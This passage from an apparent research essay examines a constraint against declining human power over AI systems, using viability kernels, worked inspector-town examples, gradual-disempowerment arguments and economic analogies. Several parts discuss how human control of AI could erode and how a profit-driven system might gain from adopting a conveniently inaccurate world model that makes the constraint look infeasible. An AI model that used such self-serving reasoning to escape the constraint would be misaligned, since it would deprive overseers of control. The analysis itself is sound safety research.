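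This happens because every additional step adds to the sum of D unless everyone has unlimited power. One remedy is to treat each final state as lasting forever. Heitzig and Potham do this in their example with the pause and destroy buttons, where a destroyed robot stays destroyed. The ending at 5 bits would then count as 3,200 instead of 32 and fail.

But this remedy can make the test far too strict for some lists of goals. If each state of the model is a separate goal, people in a final state have attained one goal and can never attain another, so they have 0 bits of power. Repeating that state for ever would leave people permanently powerless at the end of every path. Even without the repetition, a person with 10 bits would drop to 0 at the last step, and the test would reject every action that leads there. A better remedy is to give each final state an estimate of how much power people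 would have afterwards, much as a chess program evaluates the position at which its search stops. The test's result near the end of the model would then depend mostly on that estimate.

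## Whether the constraint can be met as AI capability grows

An AI system may find that none of the actions open to it is permissible. Whether this happens depends on where people and machines start and on how fast AI capability grows. The *viability kernel* of a constraint is the set of starting states from which the constraint can be met forever. At each state in the kernel, at least one action leads to another state in the kernel. If the starting state is outside the kernel, every course of action breaks the constraint within a finite time, even if the constraint is met today. Martinet (2007), in *Maximizing minimal rights for sustainability*, uses the viability kernel to work out what Solow's economy can guarantee to every generation.

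### Computing the kernel backwards

Suppose AI systems run a town's water, electricity and hospital, and people's power depends only on how many inspectors are at work checking those systems. Today there are five. Every other trained person teaches, and each teacher trains one new inspector a year. Two trained people retire each year. The non-decline constraint then requires at least five inspectors at work in every future year.

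To find the kernel, one first deletes every state with fewer than five trained people, because those states break the constraint immediately. One then deletes every state from which even the best action leads to a deleted state, and repeats this step until no more states can be deleted. The best action here is to keep exactly five people inspecting and let the rest teach.

| Trained people now | Teachers | Trained people next year | Result |
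|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | – | deleted in round 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | deleted in round 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | deleted in round 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | in the kernel |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | in the kernel |

The kernel contains every state with seven or more trained people. A town with six meets the constraint this year and next year but cannot meet it in the third. Counting only the inspectors at work would not distinguish this town from one with seven trained people.

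Some actions are unsafe even when the town is in the kernel. With eight trained people, the town can put a sixth inspector to work and keep six working forever. If it put seven to work, only one person would teach, and within two years the town would have five trained people, but the constraint would require seven.

As AI systems become more capable, keeping the same control over them may take more inspectors. If the number needed grows by a fraction *g* each year, the town must start with at least 2 + 5/(1 − *g*) trained people.

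| Yearly growth in inspectors needed | Trained people needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 |
| 19% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 68% | about 18 |
| 90% | 52 |
| 100% or more | no number is enough |

Faster required growth at first only makes the starting conditions stricter. At 100 percent a year the kernel is empty, meaning that no starting conditions are sufficient, because even a town where everybody taught could at most double its trained people in a year. The 19 percent is the yearly growth in means of control that the earlier formula required when AI capability doubled every year. If capability doubled every four months, the same formula would require 68 percent.

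Under the formula, a constraint on human power also limits how fast AI capability may grow. If people can expand their means of control by at most 10 percent a year, capability may double no more often than about every 1.8 years. If nobody can enforce this limit, the kernel is empty.

### What to do when no action is permissible

The town with six trained people is outside the kernel, but it still has to choose a plan. The table below shows how many inspectors would be at work under each of four plans.

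| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep five for as long as possible | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reduce to four for good | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reduce to three for one year | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reduce to two for one year | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The plan that obeys the constraint for longest is the worst one. A system that checked only whether power falls at the next step would choose it, because every other plan violates the constraint at the first step. Heitzig and Potham's permissibility condition, which averages over the future, would accept the last plan. If power is the base-2 logarithm of the number of inspectors, with η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 a year, the average disempowerment score D falls from 0.20 to 0.17. The constraint is therefore infeasible partly because "never decline" is read literally.

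Martinet advises a society outside the kernel to lower its goal until the goal is achievable, which here means four inspectors. Martinet also calculates which combinations of goals an economy can guarantee together. In the earlier example of Solow's economy, people could consume 3.49 a year for ever if they eventually used up the whole resource. By Martinet's formula, they could consume 3.23 if they left half of it untouched, and 2.70 if they left nine tenths. Designers could similarly calculate the number of their own means of control that people can preserve at a given level of total power.

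It would be dangerous to let the AI system alone decide that the constraint can't be met. A system whose main aim was profit would gain whenever its world model implied that the constraint was impossible to meet. Heitzig and Potham list "convenient" but inaccurate world models among the faults that independent testers should look for. Switching the system off is not necessarily safe either, because it may be the most harmful option in a town that depends on the system.

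When no action is permissible, a sensible fallback would make the system's duties stricter. The system would drop its other aim, tell people what it had found, and take the action that leaves long-term human power L highest until they set a new goal. Heitzig and Potham's policy, which favours actions with higher L, always leaves the system an action to choose, because some action always scores best. But it sets no level of L below which the system would warn people.

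### Certainty and probability

The town example assumes that the effect of every action is known. Suppose instead that each year there is an unavoidable 1 percent chance of an event that lowers human power, such as a war. The chance of a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and over five centuries it falls to 0.7 percent. If the constraint has to hold with certainty, the kernel is empty. Careful and reckless systems would then both fail the constraint, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

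People can be certain of meeting the constraint if losses have a limit and they keep a large enough reserve. If an accident could take up to two extra trained people from the town each year, nine trained people would be enough to keep five at work forever. The other four would teach, replacing the two who retire and the two who might be lost. For losses that no reserve can cover, designers have to choose how likely the constraint must be to hold, and for how long. The next table gives the highest yearly risk that each choice allows.

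| Required chance of no loss | Over a century | Over a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 145 | 1 in 1,440 |
| 90% | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 95% | 1 in 1,950 | 1 in 19,500 |
| 99% | 1 in 9,950 | 1 in 99,500 |

Over an endless future, any constant yearly risk of losing power makes a loss certain. People have a chance of never losing power only if the risk shrinks fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, the chance of never having a loss is about 82 percent. For a constraint meant to last for generations, whether the risk is falling may therefore matter more than how high it is today.

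The permissibility condition uses an average instead of requiring certainty, but this helps only with small losses, which modest gains can offset. With 10 bits of human power today and η = 1, the condition allows at most about a 0.1 percent chance of losing all of it permanently. If a 1 percent chance were unavoidable, the system would have no permissible action.

Setting an acceptable probability of loss seems better than telling the system to make that probability as small as possible, provided that people can see what the level is and who set it. Minimizing the probability is always possible and spares designers from choosing a level, but it treats losing a tenth of a bit of power the same as losing all of it, and it rules out any improvement, however large, that adds the slightest risk.

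### Absolute and relative power

Aggregate human power P contains no term for the power of AI. Suppose people start with 90 percent of all power, measured by something like the resources that people and AI can each command. Each year, people's power grows by 10 percent and AI power doubles.

| Years | Human power | AI power | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 145 | 320 | 31% |
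| 10 | 233 | 10,240 | 2% |

If everyone's attainable goals also grow by 10 percent a year, P rises by about 1.4 bits over the decade with ξ = 1, so the constraint is met throughout. Heitzig and Potham expect that a system like theirs could gain power without aiming to, which they call "inadvertent power seeking". For example, a robot might do research and tell people everything it finds, but only the robot can understand some of the findings. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power also rises.

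In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call the two possibilities relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain wealthy but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because machines outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare the relative case to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America today, which have more means of expression than ever before but are marginal in the states around them.

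A constraint on P forbids an absolute loss of human power but allows humans' share of all power to shrink. Competition from machines can still lower P, since a person's capability to attain a goal depends on what the machines will do. For example, P falls if the world model predicts that machines will buy up the farmland. But P doesn't measure how exposed people are if the prediction is wrong. People with 2 percent of all power can live very well as long as the other 98 percent is used in their favour, but they can do little if that changes.

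One could instead require that the human share of power never fall. To keep the share at 90 percent in the example, people's power would have to double every year too, or AI growth would have to slow to 10 percent a year. That is far harder than keeping P constant, and it would rule out a future in which everybody could do more than today. A falling share is worrying mainly when people couldn't take the power back, which raises the question of whose power an AI system's power counts as.

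### Power that AI systems hold for people

After ten years, people hold only 233 units of power directly, while the machines have 10,240. The human share therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the machines' power counts as human power. If nine tenths of it does, people still have 90 percent of all power.

In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano named the hopeful view on this question the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds, roughly, that people can copy whatever strategy a hostile AI system might use to gain influence, as long as they have comparable resources and AI systems that work for them. People who start with most of the resources would then end up with most of the influence, even if machines did all the work.

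There are good reasons to doubt that copying works so well. People must spend resources on needs that machines don't have, such as food and housing. Suppose hostile machines doubled their resources every year, while people, after meeting these needs, increased theirs by 90 percent. A human share of 90 percent would fall to 76 percent after twenty years and 41 percent after fifty. Supervision also takes time, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that don't. They also cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital does not preserve power in times of rapid growth. Millidge's example is England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

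Even where copying works, the machines have to follow people's instructions to meet the constraint. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, an obedient machine adds to people's power, but an AI trustee that looks after someone very well without ever taking instructions adds little, because the outcome is the same whatever that person wants. Most of the power a benevolent guardian holds would therefore not count as people's own.

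Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still have effective rights to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. These conditions are easier to check than a value of P. A patient whose AI adviser is the only one the hospital offers lacks the option of replacing it, even if the advice is excellent.

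### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Kulveit and colleagues give the most detailed argument that the constraint may become impossible to meet, although they don't discuss the constraint itself. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize power and AI progressed without sudden jumps. The economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of national income, and the share paid for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If machines do the work, people lose the leverage that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases count for less too.

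In the economy, workers stop receiving most of the money, so firms have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. In culture, ideas that badly harmed their followers used to die out with them, but machines could keep such ideas going. Kulveit and colleagues cite *rentier states* as a precedent for governments that no longer need their citizens. These states live off oil and similar revenue, so they have less need to listen to the population.

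Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can harm one another as easily as they can correct one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profit lobbying against rules that would protect workers. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. State support for people who have lost their jobs, for example, leaves them dependent on the government, as a public wealth fund does.

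AI systems may be able to meet the constraint together even if none of them can meet it alone. Suppose the systems of twenty companies each lower P by 0.01 bits a year. If one system stopped doing so, P would still fall by 0.19 bits a year, and that system would have to raise P by the same amount to offset the other nineteen. If all twenty stopped, there would be no decline to offset. The kernel is therefore larger for a group that can make binding agreements than for any single member, and a constraint written into one company's product may be infeasible because of effects the product does not cause.

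Ordinary economic figures could look good for most of a decline in human power. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Every step of automation would pass a test based on present wages until shortly before the collapse. The model illustrates a possibility and is not a forecast.

People can lose influence even if their wages hold steady. If national income starts at 100 and grows 20 percent a year while total wages stay at 60, labour's share falls from 60 percent to about 10 percent in ten years and below 2 percent in twenty. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, while labour's share of income also approaches zero. Workers in such an economy could buy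 as much as before, but they would have little power to disrupt it by striking.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a point of no return that resembles the edge of a viability kernel. In its account, governments keep moving money and experts from prevention to whatever crisis is most visible, until their capacity falls so low that rebuilding it costs more than they are willing to pay. Sahoo estimates that this takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with measures such as a right to contest AI decisions. These figures deserve little weight because they come from Sahoo's own simulation, not the history of real institutions. The idea of a threshold is more plausible than the dates, and crossing one can go unnoticed, as it does when the number of trained people in the inspectors' town drops from seven to six.

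### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out society's response. In Jedlička's reading, every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes things worse. People appear as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Workers whose jobs are at risk today are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Fear of powerful AI could even move people to prevent the outcome they fear.

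The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures, and they think people can still intervene. But they say little about how a conflict would go, apart from suggesting that AI-assisted police could suppress unrest. A viability kernel computed on the assumption that people will stay passive will be too small, because people can act to stay inside it.

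The effect of resistance depends on its timing. The writers had leverage when they went on strike because the studios still needed them. If people lose that leverage as machines take over, a protest that would succeed now might fail in twenty years, and a government might be able to ignore it. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a gradual decline could run for a long time before unrest interrupts it. The critique gives reason to doubt that human power would decline steadily, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

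Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI law than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI, so Jedlička thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely. Divergence improves the chance that some countries keep their institutions and can help others later. It does much less to keep P from falling, because P gives most weight to the people with the least power. If half of humanity stays at 10 bits and the other half drops to 5, P falls by about 4 bits with ξ = 1. So a few countries could not satisfy a constraint on the power of all humanity by protecting their own citizens well.

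### What the available measures leave out

Determining whether people are inside the kernel would require comparing the growth of AI capability with the growth of people's means of control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between the two that widens whenever capability grows faster. They say the gap is a way of organising questions and can't be calculated, because neither quantity has an agreed measure on a single scale. Control may still be adequate as the gap widens, if existing safeguards have a margin to spare, and it may be inadequate even if the gap stays constant.

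The examples above assume that AI capability doubles every year. Even if everyone agreed on a doubling time, the effect on human power would depend on whether each doubling helps people attain their goals or gets in their way, which tests of what machines can do cannot show. With the formula used earlier, a doubling every four months lowers human power by 0.6 bits a year if each doubling removes 0.2 bits, and raises it by the same amount if each adds 0.2 bits.

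No data series yet measures P. It would have to record what people could attain if they wanted to, whereas statistics record what they actually do. For example, a person who never sues anyone may or may not be able to win in court. P also depends most on the people with the least power, about whom official data are usually sparsest, and on a list of goals that nobody has agreed on. Kulveit and colleagues add that many social systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people.

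Kulveit and colleagues propose indirect measures, including AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, the proportion of widely read or watched material that people created, and the complexity of new laws. These would be worth collecting, but they measure how much AI has replaced people, which can happen without people losing power. If an AI system takes over tax returns, for example, AI's share of decisions rises and most people are probably glad of it. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence as an open question.

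Direct trials could answer part of that question. A hospital could switch off its AI system for a day each year and count how many scans its doctors still read correctly, and a city could rehearse running its water supply by hand. Repeating these exercises over the years would show whether people's own means of control were growing or shrinking. The exercises could reveal, for example, that a town had six trained people left when it needed seven, though they would not give a value for P.

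## Whether the constraint holds humanity at a low level of power

People might be able to meet a constraint for ever and still regret adopting it. Solow raised this kind of objection to his own criterion, maximin. He conceded that it perpetuates poverty unless the starting stock of capital is large enough for a decent standard of living. He also conceded that it gives no reason why anyone should have built up that capital in the first place.

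In the example of Solow's economy, a society that starts with 100 units of capital can consume 3.49 a year forever. With 10 units and the same amount of the resource, it can consume 2.09 a year, which is 40 percent less. With one unit, it can consume 1.26. Under maximin, every later generation consumes the same amount as the first.

To escape poverty, some generation has to consume less than the poor society could sustain. Suppose people with 10 units of capital could sustain consumption of 2.09 a year, but consume 1.88 for thirty years, invest the difference, and use the resource in the way that most improves their prospects. Their successors can then consume 2.39 a year forever. The first generation consumes 10 percent less so that all later ones can consume 14 percent more, and within about 21 years the extra consumption equals the total the first generation gave up. Maximin rules out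 this plan because the first generation would be the worst-off.

The same could happen to people whose means of control are already weak. If AI systems run most of a country by the time anyone adopts the constraint, and each person has 3 bits of power left (eight attainable goals), a society guided by maximin might keep everyone at that level.

### Growth that the constraint permits

Unlike maximin, a non-decline constraint sets only a lower limit, so it accepts a rising path such as C. A poor society that has never consumed more than 1.88 a year may stay at that level for thirty years and then rise to 2.39.

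But if it has been consuming 2.09, the most it could sustain, the cut to 1.88 breaks the constraint. Without technical progress, people can grow richer under the constraint only if they have been consuming less than they could sustain. The constraint restricts growth in human power less, because new technology can raise power without anyone giving something up first. In the earlier formula with θ = +0.2, people who keep their own means of control constant gain 0.2 bits a year, and the constraint permits the full gain.

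The constraint permits growth in human power but does not cause it. In the talk *Sustainability*, Solow said that sustainability has "nothing necessarily to do with growth". Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre accordingly use two criteria in *A Dynamic Analysis of Human Welfare in a Warming Planet*, maximin and a separate one for sustainable growth. A system that manages deliveries under a non-decline constraint could leave everybody's power unchanged for centuries. People would have to raise it themselves or use other systems designed to do so. The objection to the constraint is therefore strongest where the constraint hinders these efforts.

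### Gains that require a temporary loss

A hospital that switches off its AI system for a day each year, to test how well its doctors still read scans, lowers its patients' power that day. Read strictly, a constraint on P forbids this test, even though it is one of the few ways to learn whether people's means of control still work. The constraint would also forbid taking inspectors off their work for a month of training.

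Heitzig and Potham's permissibility condition is more flexible, because it compares today's disempowerment score with a discounted average of later scores. Suppose people have 10 bits of power, fall to 9 for a while, and then have 12 forever. With η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the score is twice today's during the dip and a quarter of today's afterwards. The first 55 steps carry 42 percent of the weight, so a 55-step dip passes with an average of 0.99 times today's score, but a 56-step dip fails.

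The following table gives the longest dip that passes, in steps, for people who start with 10 bits.

| Power during the dip | 11 bits afterwards | 12 bits afterwards | Unlimited power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 bits | 40 | 55 | 68 |
| 8 bits | 15 | 22 | 28 |
| 7 bits | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 bits | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The condition allows shallow dips in power to last a long time but requires deep ones to be very short, however large the gain that follows. It rules out a total loss even for a single step. These limits seem sensible if a step is a week. But if a step is a year, the condition would let a system halve people's attainable goals for 55 years, and many of those who bore the loss would not live to see the gain. Governments have often asked for such sacrifices and not delivered what they promised, which is a fair argument for the strict constraint.

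The condition may also fail to keep a system to its original plan. Once the dip has begun, people have 9 bits, and the test compares their future power with that level. If the system's owner then changes the plan and leaves people at 9 bits permanently, the new plan also passes. Each action was permissible when the system took it, but people end up with half as many attainable goals and nothing in return. The earlier guarantee that long-run power is at least as high as at any previous step assumes that the system correctly predicts its own later behaviour, and nobody can predict a change of owner with certainty.

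A binding commitment would help. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single perfectly rational person, a system that fully maximises L does at least as well if it commits in advance to what it would do anyway, because the person can then plan around it. For a temporary loss, the commitment would have to bind the owner as well as the machine.

### Gains that cannot last

On path D, the four generations have 10, 12, 10 and 10 bits of power. No generation has less power than on path A, which stays at 10, and the second has four times as many attainable goals. Yet the strict constraint accepts A and rejects D. This seems to benefit no one, since the third and fourth generations have 10 bits on either path.

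Suppose a town receives a grant of $1 million a year for ten years, and an AI system decides how to spend it. If the system pays for free legal advice, buses and evening classes, residents have 12 bits of power until the money runs out and 10 bits again afterwards. The permissibility condition accepts the first step, since the average score is below today's. But when the grant ends, the drop from 12 bits to 10 multiplies the score by four, so the system has no permissible action. If it looks ahead far enough to avoid this, it will not offer the services at all.

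It could instead save most of the grant. At 4 percent interest, the ten payments support about $324,000 a year for ever, starting immediately. Residents would gain less each year, but later generations would gain too. Where a gain can be saved, the constraint turns a short benefit into a lasting one, much as the reinvestment rule does with oil. But many gains cannot be saved. A company may offer a useful service free for two years, or a gifted teacher may offer to spend one summer in the town. Under the strict constraint, the system would have to turn both down.

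A temporary gain may do more harm than path D suggests, because people adapt to it. Residents who rely on free legal advice for ten years may stop learning to deal with officials themselves, and local solicitors may close their offices. The path would then be 10, 12, 9, 9, which even maximin ranks below a steady 10. A system that expects such a drop has good reason to refuse the gain, but the argument for refusing is weak when the gain leaves people's own means of control intact.

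### Consumers who accept no decline

Dybvig (1995), in *Dusenberry's Ratcheting of Consumption*, worked out how a person living off their wealth behaves if they regard any fall in consumption as infinitely bad. The motive may be habit or long-term commitments, such as those of a university that has hired permanent staff and accepted donations for particular buildings.

The person can put money into a safe asset that pays interest at rate r, or into a risky one with expected return m and volatility s. They discount the future at rate d, and the number a expresses their aversion to risk. In a working-paper version, Dybvig (1993) proves that they can meet the constraint only if r is positive and the consumption they are used to is no more than the interest on their wealth at the safe rate. Within that limit, they let consumption rise just enough to keep it at or above a fraction b of their wealth,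 where

q = (m − r)² / (2s²)

h = [√((d + q − r)² + 4rq) − (d + q − r)] / (2r)

b = r · (a − h) / a

Since consumption never falls, it rises only when wealth reaches a new high, apart from a possible jump at the start. Dybvig illustrates the solution with a safe rate of 5 percent, an expected return of 13 percent, a volatility of 20 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and a = 2.5. These values give h = 0.70 and b = 3.6 percent, so someone with $100 and no earlier habits starts by spending $3.61 a year.

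*Sustainability in a Risky World* (Campbell and Martin, 2022) gives a formula for how much people without such a constraint spend. With the same numbers, they spend 6.9 percent of their wealth. A person who accepts no decline therefore starts by spending little more than half as much as an equally rich person without the constraint.

*Optimal consumption choice with intolerance for declining standard of living* (2007) shows that a consumer who accepts no decline always consumes the highest amount reached so far by an ordinary consumer with less initial wealth. In Dybvig's example, the first consumer has $100 and the ordinary consumer has $52. The $48 difference pays for the guarantee that consumption will never fall.

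These results imply that if both consumers start with $100 and face the same good and bad years, the cautious one needs about twenty years on average to reach the $6.92 that the ordinary one spent in the first year. The ordinary consumer's spending will almost certainly fall at times, but it has only about a one-in-five chance of ever falling as low as $3.61, the amount the cautious one spent in the first year. In the long run, consumption grows at the same average rate for both, so the constraint doesn't stop growth, but it makes people start much lower and they usually stay behind.

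The cautious consumer's investments also depend on how much room there is above what they are committed to. They first set aside enough in the safe asset to pay for their present consumption for ever, which takes c/r if they consume c. The amount they put at risk is a fixed multiple of the rest:

risky investment = (m − r) / (h · s²) × (wealth − c/r)

| Yearly consumption from $100 | Needed to secure it for ever | Left over | Put at risk |
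|---|---|---|---|
| $3.61 | $72 | $28 | $80 |
| $4.00 | $80 | $20 | $57 |
| $4.50 | $90 | $10 | $29 |
| $5.00 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

The amount at risk can exceed what is left over because the person sells risky assets as prices fall, soon enough to protect the sum they need. In the last row, they spend all the interest on their wealth and can't take any risk, so they will have exactly $5 a year forever.

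That row is the closest counterpart to a society held at a low level of power. If people are committed to the most power that their means of control can safely support, a single experiment might break the constraint, so they never experiment and never gain anything. They get stuck at that level regardless of what would be good for them. If they had been used to slightly less power, they would have had room to experiment and might have ended up with far more.

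### When standing still seems safest

The strict constraint holds humanity at a low level of power because it allows no chance of a loss, and nearly every change that could greatly increase human power, such as a new medicine or a new form of government, could also reduce it.

The constraint has an even odder effect on someone too poor to be sure of meeting it. In *Minimizing the Probability of Ruin when Consumption is Ratcheted*, Bayraktar and Young (2008) study such a person, whose consumption is a fixed share of the most wealth they have ever had. The strategy that makes them least likely to run out of money never lets their wealth exceed its previous maximum, because a new maximum would permanently raise what they have to consume.

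An AI system that minimised the chance of ever violating a rolling non-decline constraint would have a similar reason to prevent new highs in human power. It might deliver a good year's benefits only up to last year's level, even when it could provide the rest without sacrificing anything else. The system would then be actively limiting people's power, which is worse than failing to help them.

Keeping human power at its current level is safe only if there is a way to do so without risk. Dybvig's consumer needs a riskless asset with a positive interest rate. If that rate were zero, any positive level of consumption would eventually use up the money, and risky investments could not guarantee that it would last. Human power may have no counterpart to the riskless asset. If more capable AI by itself wears down people's means of control, refusing every change still leads to a loss, and a cautious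 system would have to compare the risks of acting and waiting.

The freeze largely disappears if the constraint applies to expected values. Campbell and Martin require that expected discounted future utility not be expected to decline. This limits how much people consume but doesn't change how they divide their wealth between safe and risky assets. With steady risks and no sudden crashes, the limit is exactly halfway between the safe rate and the expected return on their whole portfolio. With Dybvig's numbers, these are 5 and 11.4 percent, so people may consume up to 8.2 percent of their wealth.

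| Requirement | Spending from $100 in the first year |
|---|---|
| Consumption never falls | $3.61 |
| No constraint | $6.92 |
| Expected utility does not decline | up to $8.20 |

An ordinary consumer with these preferences already stays within the last limit, so the requirement would not change their choices. It would restrict only someone who discounted the future at more than 8.2 percent a year. Average consumption still has to rise over time, because risky investments widen the range of possible outcomes for later generations, who need a higher average to make up for the extra risk.

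This result also applies to the permissibility condition. If one person has *n* attainable goals, the disempowerment score is *n* to the power of −η. Campbell and Martin's utility function has the same form, with consumption in place of *n* and risk aversion of 1 + η. Dybvig's figure of 2.5 for risk aversion corresponds to η = 1.5. In Campbell and Martin's model, the permissibility condition sets the same limit of 8.2 percent.

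In the model, however, wealth that falls by half can grow back at the same rate as before, because returns are equally good every year. Lost power may be much harder to recover if the loss includes the ability to inspect machines or to vote out a government. A test of expected power avoids most of the stagnation with little downside when people can reverse a change, but some of the strict constraint's excessive caution may be worth having when they cannot.

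*Duesenberry's Theory of Consumption* (2018) models people who lose utility each time they lower their consumption. Dybvig's consumer is the extreme case in which this loss is infinite. A finite loss leads to behaviour between that extreme and the case with no loss. Someone who dislikes declines but doesn't rule them out entirely can therefore avoid much of the stagnation.

### Timber from the national forests

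The United States has applied a non-decline rule to timber. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 limits the timber that the Forest Service may sell from each national forest to an amount it could remove every year in perpetuity. Under regulations from 1982, the ordinary sales plan for a forest also had to schedule at least as much timber for each decade as for the one before. Foresters call this second rule *non-declining even flow*.

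The rule mattered most in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, which held far more timber than the younger stands that would replace them and added little new wood. Suppose a forest holds 1,000 units of old timber that has stopped growing, and replanted land could supply 15 units a year from the fiftieth year onward. Loggers could cut 20 units a year for fifty years and 15 a year after that. The rule forbids this plan because the harvest would drop from 20 to 15. It allows 15 a year from the start, which leaves 250 units of old timber standing after fifty years.

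This is path D again. Under the faster plan, buyers today would get a third more timber and no later generation would get less. Economists who criticised the rule objected on much the same grounds, and also because it gave little weight to prices or to how fast the trees were growing.

Its defenders pointed to the towns that depended on sawmills. If a harvest rises for a few decades and then falls, people build mills, houses and schools that they later have to abandon. A steady harvest prevents this. For the same reason, Dybvig's university avoids hiring staff it may have to dismiss. Conservationists favoured slow cutting for another reason. An old forest shelters animals and plants that a young plantation cannot support, and harvest figures don't measure that benefit.

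The rule also had a side effect known as the *allowable cut effect*. If foresters expected new planting to produce more timber, they could raise the permitted harvest immediately, because the old trees would supply the extra timber until the new ones were ready. In the example, if foresters expected better seedlings to supply 18 units a year instead of 15, loggers could start cutting 18 at once. If the seedlings then failed, loggers would already have cut the extra old timber.

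The same mistake can affect long-term human power L. If a world model predicts that new institutions will give people more power in thirty years, a system may use up some of people's existing means of control without showing a decline in L. If the forecast is too optimistic, people will have lost the reserve they needed in case it was wrong.

The rule did not keep harvests from falling. National forests supplied more than 12 billion board feet a year in the late 1980s and only about 2 billion by the early 2000s. Court rulings and new plans to protect the northern spotted owl and other wildlife account for much of the drop. The rule governed what the Forest Service planned to sell, but it could not bind later courts and governments with other aims for the forests. The act also lets the Secretary of Agriculture depart from the even flow for a decade to meet a forest's other purposes. A non-decline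 constraint on AI systems would face similar pressures, and people who adopt one should expect their successors to revise it.

### Whether each group stays where it is

Even if humanity's power as a whole stayed level, the power of particular groups could change. In *Intragenerational Inequality Aversion and Intergenerational Equity*, Martinet, Del Campo and Cairns (2022) study the corresponding problem in economics, in which a society cares about inequality both within and between generations. Aggregate human power P accounts only for inequality among people living at the same time, while long-term human power L also accounts for inequality between generations, through the parameter η.

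The next table shows four ways to divide power between two people, with ξ = 1. All four have the same P of 7.91 bits.

| Stronger person | Weaker person | Ratio of attainable goals |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 7.91 | unlimited |
| 12 | 8 | 16 to 1 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 8.91 | 8.91 | 1 to 1 |

Keeping P constant almost fixes the power of the weaker person, who can never have less than 7.91 bits, or more than 8.91 without overtaking the other. It barely restricts the stronger person. Starting from the second row, a system could make the two equal or let the gap grow without limit and still satisfy the constraint.

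Because the constraint applies to aggregate power, it can allow reforms that take power from some people and give it to others. When a country extends the vote, those who could already vote lose some influence. If such a reform takes the stronger person from 12 bits to 11 and the weaker from 8 to 9, P rises to 8.68. A separate non-decline constraint for every group would forbid this reform, since one group would lose a bit. In the past, such a constraint would have protected slave owners' power over other people.

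But it protects individuals less than the two-person table suggests. In a population of a million people who each have 10 bits, one person could lose everything without changing P if everyone else gained about 0.0015 bits. Heitzig and Potham's proof that no gain to others can offset the loss of someone's last bit holds only if those others are few enough. An extension of their argument shows that one person's loss of all 10 bits can be offset only if more than 2^(10ξ) − 1 others gain, which is more than 1,023 people if ξ = 1 and more than about a billion if ξ = 3.

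Solow's objection about a poor start also applies within a generation. Suppose half of humanity has 10 bits of power and the other half has 5. The constraint is satisfied even if the weaker half stays at 5 bits forever, with 32 attainable goals per person, while the stronger half gains power every year. However much the stronger half gains, P rises by less than 0.05 bits. Lifting the weaker half by a single bit would raise P by nearly a full bit, but the constraint doesn't require it.

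## Floors, mixed criteria and other ways to loosen the constraint

Several rules would allow some of the temporary sacrifices, short-lived gains and risks that a strict non-decline constraint forbids. Economists who found maximin too rigid have proposed criteria that still protect the worst-off generation but let others do better, and two of these can be applied to human power. Designers of AI systems could also drop the constraint and have a system favour whatever raises long-term power, or keep a floor and tolerate brief dips below it.

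### Minimal rights

Long and Martinet (2016), in *How to Take Rights Seriously*, object that a society which adds up everyone's welfare may sacrifice one generation without limit, as long as others gain enough. They would guarantee every generation certain minimum levels, such as a minimum of consumption or a stock of the resource that nobody may touch. If these levels are too high, no path can meet them, and even achievable levels usually cost some welfare. A society therefore chooses the levels and the path together, by maximising

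θ · R(μ) + (1 − θ) · W

Here μ is the list of guaranteed levels, R is the value society puts on them, and W is discounted welfare. The weight θ lies between 0 and 1. Long and Martinet take it as given and suggest reading it as the political weight of people who don't judge policies by welfare alone.

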